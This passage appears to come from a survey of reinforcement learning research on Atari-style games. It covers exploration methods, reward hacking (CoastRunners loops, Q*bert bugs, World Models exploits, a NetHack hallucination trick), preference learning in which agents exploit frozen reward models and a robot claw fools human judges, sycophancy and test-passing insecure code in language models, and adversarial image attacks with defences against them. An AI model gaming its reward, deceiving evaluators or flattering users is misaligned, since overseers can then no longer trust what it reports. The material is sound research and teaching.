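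The result depends on the archive, which makes restoring saved games useful. The planner UCT can also restore saved games, but it scores 0 in Montezuma's Revenge because there are too many possible sequences of actions to search.

The 2019 paper also describes a case where its approach would fail. Suppose an agent has to cross a busy road and can either run through traffic or take a longer route over a bridge. In a repeatable simulator, it will eventually find a sequence of actions that gets it through the traffic unharmed. This route is shorter, so it replaces the bridge in the archive. The second phase then can't produce a reliable agent, because no policy can make that crossing safely when the traffic varies.

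Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues answered the objection in *First return, then explore* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021) with a version that doesn't restore saved games. It trains a policy to reach a target cell, given as part of its input, by following the best known route one cell at a time. The agent plays with random variation from the start, so it needs no second phase. After reaching a cell, it explores either by taking random actions or by giving the policy further targets. In both games tested, exploring with the policy led to more than four times as many new cells as taking random actions, because the agent could reuse skills such as getting past an obstacle.

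This version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!, well above human averages in both. These scores show that returning to promising places works without saved games. But the cells were based on the room and position, so the scores don't show that the method works with neither saved games nor knowledge of the particular game. Saved games also remained a large advantage. The 2020 agents, which had them and the same kind of knowledge, averaged 1.7 million in Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 in Pitfall!.

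Ecoffet and colleagues improved how the program chooses its cells in the version that used only shrunken screens. Using saved games, it beat the average human in Pitfall! and the other 10 difficult games they tested. At about the same time, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human reference across the Atari suite.

### Do the gains carry over to other games?

Each of these papers changed several things at once, so comparing their scores doesn't show which bonus is better. Bellemare and colleagues trained a modified DQN for up to 100 million frames in their main test, while Burda and colleagues trained with PPO for nearly 20 times as many.

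In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues combined several exploration bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow. They tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, on all seven hard games, and on easier games where exploration isn't a problem. The recent bonuses brought no significant improvement in Montezuma's Revenge or in the hard games as a group. In the easier games they could lower scores, sometimes below those of an agent that explores only by acting at random a fraction of the time.

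This seriously challenges the idea that progress in Montezuma's Revenge means progress in exploration generally. Bellemare, who led the work on pseudo-counts, was one of the researchers. However, the results apply to Rainbow, and a bonus might work better with another algorithm. Burda and colleagues found a large gain from RND when they compared PPO with and without it under the same conditions.

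The 2016 results already showed signs of the same problem. Across 60 games with sticky actions, the pseudo-count bonus raised A3C's score in some, such as Enduro (from 0 to 749) and Kangaroo (from 47 to 5,476), and lowered it in others, such as H.E.R.O. (from 32,613 to 15,077) and Up and Down (from 34,363 to 8,706). In a comparison that also included DQN, plain A3C had the best score in 26 games and A3C with the bonus in 24. The bonus diverts the agent from scoring points, which lowers its score when points are easy to find.

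### Discovered options in 2026

Wayfarer, the agent that Lintunen and Machado published in October 2026, explores with skills called options instead of a novelty bonus. The agent can choose an option in place of a single action, and each option has its own policy and a rule for when to stop. Climbing down a ladder, for instance, becomes one decision instead of many.

To find useful skills, Wayfarer learns a few features that change slowly as the agent plays. Two screens that usually occur close together in time get similar values. If a narrow passage joins two areas, a feature of this kind tends to have one value in the first area, another in the second, and to change sharply in between. An option that learns to raise or lower the feature will therefore carry the agent through the passage. For a feature u, the option's reward over three steps is

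reward = u(x at step t + 3) − u(x at step t)

A second option learns from the same quantity with its sign reversed, so it moves in the opposite direction. Wayfarer uses five features, giving it ten options in addition to the 18 joystick actions. An option has a 20% chance of stopping after each step, so it lasts five steps on average. A separate network learns from the game score when to use an option instead of an ordinary action.

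Slow changes can be irrelevant too. In Freeway, an early version of the features tracked the two slowest cars, which the agent can't influence. Lintunen and Machado then trained the network to identify the agent's actions from its observations, much as Pathak and colleagues had done to deal with the leaves. After this change, the main feature tracked the chicken's position.

With options, the agent could reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge using a handful of options instead of about 70 single actions. Options it had learned when it knew only the first room also worked in rooms it had never seen, where they let it use ropes and avoid skulls. In Private Eye, the agent learned an option that took it to an important item about 600 choices from the start.

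Lintunen and Machado also trained Wayfarer without options. After 100 million frames, the full version's median human-normalised score across the ten games was 2.5 times that of the version without options, but its mean was only 1.2 times as high. The benefit therefore varied a lot from game to game.

How results in Montezuma's Revenge compare depends heavily on training budgets. The agent DreamerV3, in the table below, learns partly from experience it simulates with a model of the game.

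| Agent | Training frames | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2016 test | 200 million | 0.02 |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 100 million | 3,439 |
| PPO | 1.97 billion | 2,497 |
| PPO with RND | 1.97 billion | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore (2019), shrunken screens | At least 16 billion | 43,763 |
| DreamerV3 | 200 million | 1,829 |
| Wayfarer | 200 million | 4,187 |

Wayfarer did much better than DreamerV3 and the other agents in its comparison, but only slightly better than the pseudo-count agent of 2016, which had half as much training. The two agents used different algorithms and were tuned separately, so this isn't a controlled test of options against bonuses. It does suggest that progress in this game with modest amounts of training has been slow.

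Wayfarer's results in the other hard games were mixed. It averaged 1,619 in Venture, above the human reference of 1,188, and 34,418 in Private Eye, about half the human score. In Solaris it scored about a third as much as DreamerV3. In Pitfall! it learned options that cross a deadly pool, jump over holes and travel underground, but it averaged −3 points. Lintunen and Machado know of no agent learning from a single stream of play that has averaged above zero in that game.

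## From 2016: Agents that exploit scores, and rewards learned from people

Better exploration helps an agent find more reward, sometimes without improving its play. Go-Explore's use of the gem bug in Montezuma's Revenge is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way the designer did not intend. An agent can do this without any notion of what the designer wanted, because training favours whatever behaviour earns reward.

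### High scores without good play

In the 2012 tests by Bellemare and colleagues, doing nothing scored best in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, because it lost no points. A game of Tennis could go on forever if no one served, so the ALE lets researchers end an episode after a set number of frames.

Other games give small rewards repeatedly, which allows the loops that Machado and colleagues warned about. The best-known loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers used in 2016. The aim is to win the race, but players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent averaged 20% more points than human players.

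Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the CoastRunners case among 26 surprising results from AI research in *AI Finds A Way*. They describe CoastRunners as an Atari game, but it isn't one of the ALE's titles. They also point out that the reward alone doesn't explain the failure. Points for targets would probably have encouraged racing if the targets had not reappeared or the course had no lagoon. A designer therefore has to check a reward against the whole environment.

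Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found two exploits in the Atari game Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its tiles. They trained their agents with an evolution strategy, which doesn't estimate the value of individual actions. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of a network, adds random noise to the 1.7 million weights of each copy, and plays one episode with each. It then combines the noise from the 50 highest-scoring copies:

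θ ← θ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and σ sets the size of the noise. The noise in the best copy is ε₁, the noise in the next best is ε₂, and so on. The factors w add up to 1 and are larger for better copies. Only the total score of an episode affects the update, so points count equally whenever the agent scores them.

One agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too, which earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could repeat this. DQN ended a training episode at each lost life, which would have discouraged this trick. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives.

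Another agent found a bug. It completed the first level and then hopped around in a way that looked random. The game didn't move on to the next level, for reasons the researchers could not work out. Instead, the tiles began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. The same network scored poorly in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in how long the agent waited at the start. Its average was still 263,242, so someone who saw only the average would think the agent was a superb player. That average is about 1,400% on the human-normalised scale if the reference is the expert from the 2013 DQN paper.

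Some strange strategies are just bad play. In Seaquest, the same method produced agents that dive to the bottom of the sea and shoot left and right until their oxygen runs out. They beat random play but score far less than a good player, so they are failing by the game's own measure. A better learning algorithm should fix that problem, but in Q*bert it might trigger the bug more reliably.

### Cheating in a simulated Doom

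An agent can also exploit errors in a simulation of its task. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for Take Cover, the ViZDoom scenario about dodging fireballs, without letting it practise in Doom. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained two networks on them. One compresses each frame into 64 numbers. The other, a recurrent network, uses the current numbers and the agent's action to predict the next numbers and whether the agent dies. Together the networks form a world model that can replace the game. A small controller with 1,088 weights then learned to survive in the world model, also through an evolution strategy.

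In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could find them. Its input included the recurrent network's internal memory, which is like giving a player access to the inner workings of the game engine. The controller could also steer into situations unlike those in the recordings, where the network's predictions were wrong.

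Ha and Schmidhuber made the exploits harder to find by adding randomness. The recurrent network predicts a range of possible next frames with a probability for each, and the simulation picks one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. They trained controllers at five temperatures, then tested each for 100 episodes in the real scenario, where an episode lasts at most 2,100 steps.

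| Temperature | Average survival in the world model | Average survival in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent got nearly perfect scores in the simulation but survived no longer in Doom than random play, which averages 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, it survived longer in Doom than in the simulation and beat the best earlier result on a public leaderboard, 820, though its survival time varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 556. At 1.30, the simulation was so difficult that the agent learned less, but its results were steadier.

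The experimenters needed the real game to find the best temperature, because scores in the world model were highest at 0.10, one of the two settings that failed completely in the real game.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

If a score counts the wrong things, one alternative is to have people judge the agent's behaviour. They can't judge all of it, since an agent may need thousands of hours of play. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour people prefer, and used its predictions as the agent's reward. Their method has four steps:

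1. The agent plays, and the program picks pairs of short clips from the recordings. Each clip covers 25 choices, or 1.7 seconds.
2. A person watches both clips and chooses the better one, calls it a tie, or says they can't tell. The program discards pairs that the person can't judge.
3. The reward model trains on these answers.
4. The agent trains with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, except that its reward now comes from the reward model.

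All four steps run at the same time, so the reward model keeps learning from clips of the agent's latest behaviour. The judges were contractors who didn't know how the method worked. They first played each game for five minutes. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen", considering only what happened in the clip and ignoring how many lives the agent had left. Each answer took three to five seconds.

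The reward model gives every moment of play a number, based on the last four frames. To train it, the program adds up these numbers over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 to turn pairwise comparisons into a scale. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

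Suppose the model gives clip 1 a total of 1.2 and clip 2 a total of 0.2. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) about 1.22, so P₁ = 3.32 / 4.54, or 73%. The program compares this prediction with the person's answer using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

P₂ is the probability for clip 2, here 27%. The values of μ record the person's answer, with 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other, or ½ each for a tie. If the person chose clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If they chose clip 2, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which raises the predicted reward for what happens in the preferred clip and lowers it for the other. The correction is proportional to the error in the prediction, which is 0.27 if the person chose clip 1 and 0.73 if they chose clip 2.

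Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction. The comparisons therefore can't determine which reward should count as zero, and the program rescales the predicted rewards before the agent uses them.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction in the example from 73% to 71%. The adjusted probability is always at least 5%, so one careless answer can't produce a loss above about 3.

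They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged their outputs. To save human time, the program chose the pairs of clips on which the three models' predictions differed most and had people judge those. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Results on seven Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on the seven games from the 2013 DQN paper. They covered the on-screen score with a black box so that agents couldn't learn to read it, and hid the signals for a lost life and the end of a game. In one set of experiments, contractors gave 5,500 answers per game, which takes about five hours. In another, code supplied the answers, called synthetic labels, by choosing the higher-scoring clip.

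Agents trained on synthetic labels came close to or matched ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong, even with only 3,300 labels. In Seaquest and Q*bert, they eventually did almost as well but learned more slowly. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a lot but did not catch up.

Human labels usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, human labels worked better than the score. The score rewards overtaking, which an agent seldom manages by accident, but the contractors also rewarded progress towards it. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

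The researchers also used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars, which the score doesn't reward. The agent stayed almost exactly even with them for much of the game, though changes in the background confused it. This experiment is closer to the method's intended use than the others because no score for this behaviour existed, but that also meant the researchers could only judge the result by watching.

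Human labels were already cheap at this scale. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

### Adding demonstrations

Preferences can guide an agent only towards behaviour that appears in its clips. If an agent never reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge, no clip shows it doing so, and people have nothing useful to compare. Ibarz and colleagues therefore combined preferences with demonstrations by a professional games tester.

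Their agent first learns to imitate the demonstrations. It then plays, an annotator compares clips of its play, and a reward model learns from these comparisons as before. The agent continues training with a version of DQN that always keeps the demonstrations in its replay buffer. An extra loss term keeps the value of the demonstrator's actions above that of the alternatives.

They tested this on nine games: six from the earlier work and three that are hard to explore (H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). The largest experiments used 6,800 labels, with 500 collected before the main training and the rest at a gradually decreasing rate. Others used half, a quarter or a sixth as many.

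In their summary, Ibarz and colleagues report that the combination beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it did so in every game except Private Eye, where preferences made the agent worse. They could fix this with extra labels from a program that paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and marked the demonstration as better. The same method hurt performance in Breakout, because the tester never tunnelled behind the wall.

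Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They made the biggest difference in the three games that are hard to explore and in Q*bert. With preferences alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, helped considerably.

The table below compares the demonstrator's average with two agents that learned from the demonstrations. One then trained on the real score, and the other on a reward model learned from 6,800 synthetic labels and the automatic ones.

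| Game | Demonstrator | Agent with learned reward | Agent with real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| H.E.R.O. | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

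The agent trained on the learned reward did better than the agent trained on the real score in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. The agent with the real score had a large advantage, since it received a reward at every step, while the labels covered less than 1% of the other agent's experience. Ibarz and colleagues describe the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman. That standard is easy to meet in Pong, where the demonstrator lost to the computer opponent by eight points on average.

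The agent did so poorly in Seaquest because it never learned to surface for air. The experimenters had replaced the end-of-game signal with a small penalty, which the agent could more than make up for by shooting enemies instead of surfacing. Preferences also don't show how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 and to one worth 100, and both comparisons get the same label. The reward model can learn the difference only if other pairs happen to include rewards in between.

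### Where human labels went wrong

Ibarz and colleagues repeated some experiments with human annotators, who were again contractors. The human labels worked better than the synthetic ones only in Beam Rider. In most games the two worked about equally well, but in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong the human labels were clearly worse.

Simple errors explain part of this. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong, judging by the score. When the researchers added errors to the synthetic labels at similar rates, performance hardly fell in most games, but it fell noticeably in Montezuma's Revenge.

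The annotators also wanted something slightly different from what the game scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the explorer died, although the game doesn't subtract points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes let the ball go because the next one would be easy to hit. The contractors' instructions for Breakout began with "hit the ball with the paddle", so the annotators may have been doing as they were told.

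These are reward hacks too, but the flawed reward came from people. Each answer was a reasonable opinion about 1.7 seconds of play, but together they defined a task in which dropping the ball can be worthwhile. Ibarz and colleagues found something similar when annotators tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction. The agents ended up repeating pointless movements.

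To find out why an agent did badly, the researchers distinguished four possible causes. The reward model might not fit the labels, the agent might fail to maximise the predicted reward, the labels might contain mistakes, or the annotator might want something other than points. They plotted predicted reward against the real score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect reward model would give a straight line.

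How well the model predicted individual labels was a poor guide to how well it performed over longer stretches. In Enduro, its loss was more than four times the lowest possible value because many pairs of clips differed by a single point. It had still learned that crashes are bad, and its predictions followed the score closely over 1,000 steps. In Q*bert, the model trained on human labels missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but this hardly mattered over longer stretches.

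### What happened when the labelling stopped

The reward model and the agent usually learn together. To test what happens when the reward model stops learning, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. One might expect this to help, since the new agent starts with a fully trained reward model.

It didn't significantly help in any game. In H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward kept rising during training while their real score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that earned high reward from the reward model but not from the game. A lack of labels can't explain this, since these reward models were trained on the full 6,800.

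A likely explanation is that the labels covered only the first agent's behaviour, so the reward model had to extrapolate to everything else. A new agent takes a different path through the game and may reach a situation where the predicted reward is far too high. Training then makes it more likely to return there. Timing errors can also create loopholes. For example, if a model gives the reward slightly before the agent picks up an object, the agent might collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the object without touching it.

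When labelling continues, such an exploit soon appears in the clips. The annotator prefers other clips, so the reward model lowers its estimate and the agent no longer gains from the exploit. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the real score drop for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained errors. However, they found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

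Christiano and colleagues had seen the same problem a year earlier. When they collected all the labels at the beginning, some of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. These agents played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots over and over.

The researchers could detect these failures because they could check the hidden game score. Without that score, the steady rise in predicted reward would have looked like success.

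Continued labelling works only if the annotator recognises the exploit. The experiments with frozen models evidently relied on synthetic labels, which came from a program that knew the real score and so couldn't be fooled about which clip earned more points. Human annotators can be fooled, as in another experiment from the work on human preferences that Dharna and colleagues describe. A simulated robot claw that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. People were still giving feedback, but they preferred those clips. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

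### Using uncertainty to find a bad reward model

A single reward model doesn't show how uncertain its scores are. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) considered many reward models that could all explain the same preferences. If these models give an agent's behaviour very different scores, the preferences aren't enough to determine whether that behaviour is good.

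They started with 12 demonstrations of each game, ranked from worst to best, which gives 66 pairs. First they trained a network to summarise each screen s as a list of 64 numbers, φ(s). A reward model is then just a list of 64 weights, w, and the reward for a screen is w · φ(s). If Φ is the sum of φ(s) over a whole episode, the model's total for that episode is w · Φ. The probability of a set of weights, given the rankings, is

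P(w | rankings) ∝ P(w) × ∏ exp(β w · Φ_better) / (exp(β w · Φ_better) + exp(β w · Φ_worse))

The product has one factor for each ranked pair, given by the same Bradley-Terry formula. P(w) is the probability of w before seeing any rankings, and β sets how much to trust the rankings. Brown and colleagues sampled values of w in proportion to their probability given the rankings. Because the totals Φ never change, testing a new w takes only a few multiplications, and a laptop could draw 100,000 samples in five minutes.

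To evaluate an agent, they computed its average Φ and its return under every sampled reward model. They reported the mean return and the 5th percentile, a cautious estimate because 95% of the sampled models give a return at least that high. As a test, they compared an agent that does nothing with agents at different stages of ordinary training and, in Breakout, with an agent trained on the single most probable reward model.

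| Game and agent | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, early in training | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider, later in training | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, early in training | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, later in training | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward model | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

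In Beam Rider, the agent that does nothing has the highest mean predicted return. Better players survive longer, so many of the sampled models give a little reward for each step. Doing nothing keeps the game going until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps, and the small rewards add up. But other models that fit the rankings equally well give a small negative reward per step. Those add up too, so the agent's 5th percentile is extremely low and correctly ranks it last in the group.

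Breakout shows the limits of this check. The agent with by far the best real score also has the lowest 5th percentile. None of the demonstrations scored more than 32, so none had hit the upper rows of bricks, and the rankings could not rule out that hitting them is bad. The agent that never releases the ball has a 5th percentile of 1.0, slightly above that of an agent that does score points. A low 5th percentile means that the agent's behaviour is unfamiliar, which may be because it is a hack or because it is better than anything in the demonstrations.

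It can still help people decide what to look at. Brown and colleagues took one episode from each of these two agents, ranked the skilled agent's above all the demonstrations and the idle agent's below them, and repeated the calculation. These two extra rankings corrected both errors, raising the skilled agent's 5th percentile from −370.2 to 289.1 and lowering the idle agent's to −13.5.

They also tried to fool the reward models. A person played Beam Rider while only pretending to try, moving and shooting but avoiding hitting enemies. The mean and the 5th percentile both ranked this game below a good one and below a bad one played in earnest, as the real scores did. This suggests that, at least in Beam Rider, the models had learned to reward hitting enemies and not just moving and shooting.

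### From game clips to language models

AI companies later used preference learning to train language models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips of a game. A reward model learns from their choices, and the language model trains on the predicted reward. Language models also learn from large amounts of human writing, so one might hope they would pick up what people mean by a task and not only what the reward measures.

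Dharna and colleagues argue that this has not solved reward hacking and can make it worse. One of their examples is sycophancy, in which a chatbot trained to be helpful or persuasive tells users what they already believe. Like the robot claw, it does what looks good to the person judging it. Another example is code that passes its tests but contains security flaws. Their collection shows that reward hacking still occurs in many kinds of system, but it can't show how common the problem is, because they selected the cases for being surprising.

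A case from the dungeon game NetHack suggests why more capable systems might find more exploits. Researchers built a reward model from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress, then used it to train an agent. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent achieved a 40% success rate, far better than earlier methods, but it had never left the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster change its appearance at each step. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete.

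The flaw was in the task's check, and earlier agents had never found it. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had helped their agent explore better, so it came across rarer parts of the game.

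## From 2017: Altered images and what they show about trained agents

Two agents can earn the same score while relying on different parts of the screen. In Breakout, for example, one may follow the ball while the other follows some detail that happens to coincide with success. From 2017, researchers looked for such differences by altering the image a trained agent receives and checking whether its action changed. They used this technique to find out how easily an agent can be misled and which parts of the image affect its decisions. These tests left the game itself unchanged, while later ones changed its rules or objects.

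### Changes too small to see

Researchers already knew that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph can make a neural network mislabel it. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested whether game-playing agents have the same weakness. They altered each image x with the fast gradient sign method:

change = ε × sign(∇ₓ J)

J is an error measure that counts the agent's preferred action as correct, so raising J makes the agent less likely to choose that action. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether to increase or decrease each number in the image to raise J. The method moves every number in that direction by the same small amount, ε.

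These small changes add up across the agents' input, which was four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If a network were a weighted sum with weights of equal size, changes in the worst direction would shift its output about 168 times as much as random changes of the same size, which mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found that crafted changes were orders of magnitude more effective than random noise in Pong.

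Huang and colleagues trained agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, and tested them in Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the average score by half or more. This is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so saving the altered image in one would erase the change. To make a change this small, an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software.

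An attacker can instead change a few pixels by a large amount. In Pong, one such change drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. For the same total change, altering a few pixels did the most damage. DQN agents were generally more vulnerable than the others.

Networks trained on the same game share some weaknesses, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent's own network. Huang and colleagues also computed image changes using a different network trained on the same game. These usually did less damage but still lowered scores considerably in most games, even when the two networks had learned with different algorithms.

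### Attacking at the right moment

A wrong move in Pong costs little when the ball is far away and loses the point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the agent's own preferences to find the critical moments:

c(s) = probability of the most likely action − probability of the least likely action

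Suppose an agent gives its three actions probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32% while the ball is far away. Then c, the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, is 0.03, and the choice hardly matters. If the probabilities become 95%, 3% and 2% as the ball arrives, c rises to 0.93. The attacker alters the image only when c passes a threshold, and chooses the change so that the agent takes the action it had ranked last.

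In five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) later defeated a DQN agent in Breakout by attacking only 1% of the frames.

Lin and colleagues also steered agents towards target situations. They trained a network to predict future frames, searched for a sequence of actions leading to the target, and altered each image so that the agent took the next action in the sequence. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the future harder to predict. The targets were situations that random play had reached, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause a particular disaster.

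Altered images can also improve an agent's play. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Space Invaders experiments in which targeted changes to the images raised DQN's score almost to the average of Rainbow, a stronger agent.

### Training against the worst permitted image

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that including altered images in training, an obvious defence, mostly failed. A Pong agent trained with half its frames under attack still lost every point when attacked, and it scored only 10 on normal images, compared with 21 for ordinary DQN.

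They first defined a problem in which an adversary may show the agent any image from a permitted set B(s) in each situation s, while the game continues from the true situation. In their three-state example, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100, which falls to 0 if the adversary can show the agent the wrong state. Acting at random has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because a random choice doesn't depend on what the agent observes. An agent can therefore become more robust by ignoring information, but its normal performance gets worse.

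Zhang and colleagues then proved a limit on the damage. If D is the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that a permitted image can cause, the loss in value is at most αD, where

α = 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × largest possible reward

With γ at 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward. The discounted return always lies between −100 and +100 times that reward, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 1%. In practice, the limit is more useful as a reason to keep the agent's choices steady than as a guarantee about its score.

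For DQN, they added a penalty to the usual training error. If a* is the preferred action for the unaltered image s, the penalty is

max { max [ q(ŝ, a) − q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

The inner maximum covers every permitted image ŝ and every action a other than a*. Suppose a Pong agent values moving up at 0.60 and down at 0.50, but the worst permitted image changes these values to 0.52 and 0.55. The penalty is then 0.55 − 0.52 = 0.03. Training reduces the penalty until the value of moving up exceeds that of any other action by the margin c, even on the worst image.

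One way to look for the worst permitted image is to take repeated small steps along the gradient, though this may miss it. Convex relaxation instead calculates a limit on how far any permitted change can shift the agent's outputs. The limit may overstate the possible shift, but if the preferred action still ranks first at that limit, no permitted change can alter the agent's choice.

Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255, or one brightness level. The table compares ordinary DQN with their state-adversarial version, SA-DQN, which they trained using convex relaxation.

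| Game | DQN, normal | DQN, attacked | SA-DQN, normal | SA-DQN, attacked | Actions guaranteed unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

In Road Runner, SA-DQN scored about 44,700 with or without the attack, but only 47.5% of its actions were guaranteed not to change under it. For the rest, the evidence of robustness is that the attacks tested didn't work, and a better attack might. Even in Pong, the guarantee covers only changes of one brightness level, and a guaranteed action can still be a bad choice.

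### Realistic false images

Stronger attacks soon followed, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that the methods for keeping an agent's choices steady were not robust enough against them. Later defences trained the agent against an adversary that also learns, or estimated the agent's worst-case return during training.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the newer defences looked strong partly because the attacks barely changed what the image showed. Adding slight noise to a picture of a road, for example, doesn't move the pedestrian. The paper's attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The model learns to produce a plausible next frame from recent ones, and the attacker steers it towards frames that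 make the agent choose badly. A second network keeps the frames realistic.

They tested this in Atari games, a driving simulator and Doom. The table gives average scores when the attacker could alter the frame at every step and used the version of SHIFT that bases each false frame on the recent true frames. DMBP is a defence that uses its own diffusion model to reconstruct the true image.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom |
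|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75.4 |
| DQN, attacked | −21.0 | 1.2 | −354.0 |
| SA-DQN, attacked | −21.0 | 19.4 | −375.0 |
| DQN with DMBP, attacked | −14.0 | 22.0 | −184.8 |

SA-DQN did no better than ordinary DQN in Pong or Doom. Its guarantees still hold, because the attack changed the images by more than its training allowed for. The attack was less effective when it altered the images at only a quarter of the steps. In Doom, SA-DQN then kept 62.2 points and the agent with DMBP kept 65.4.

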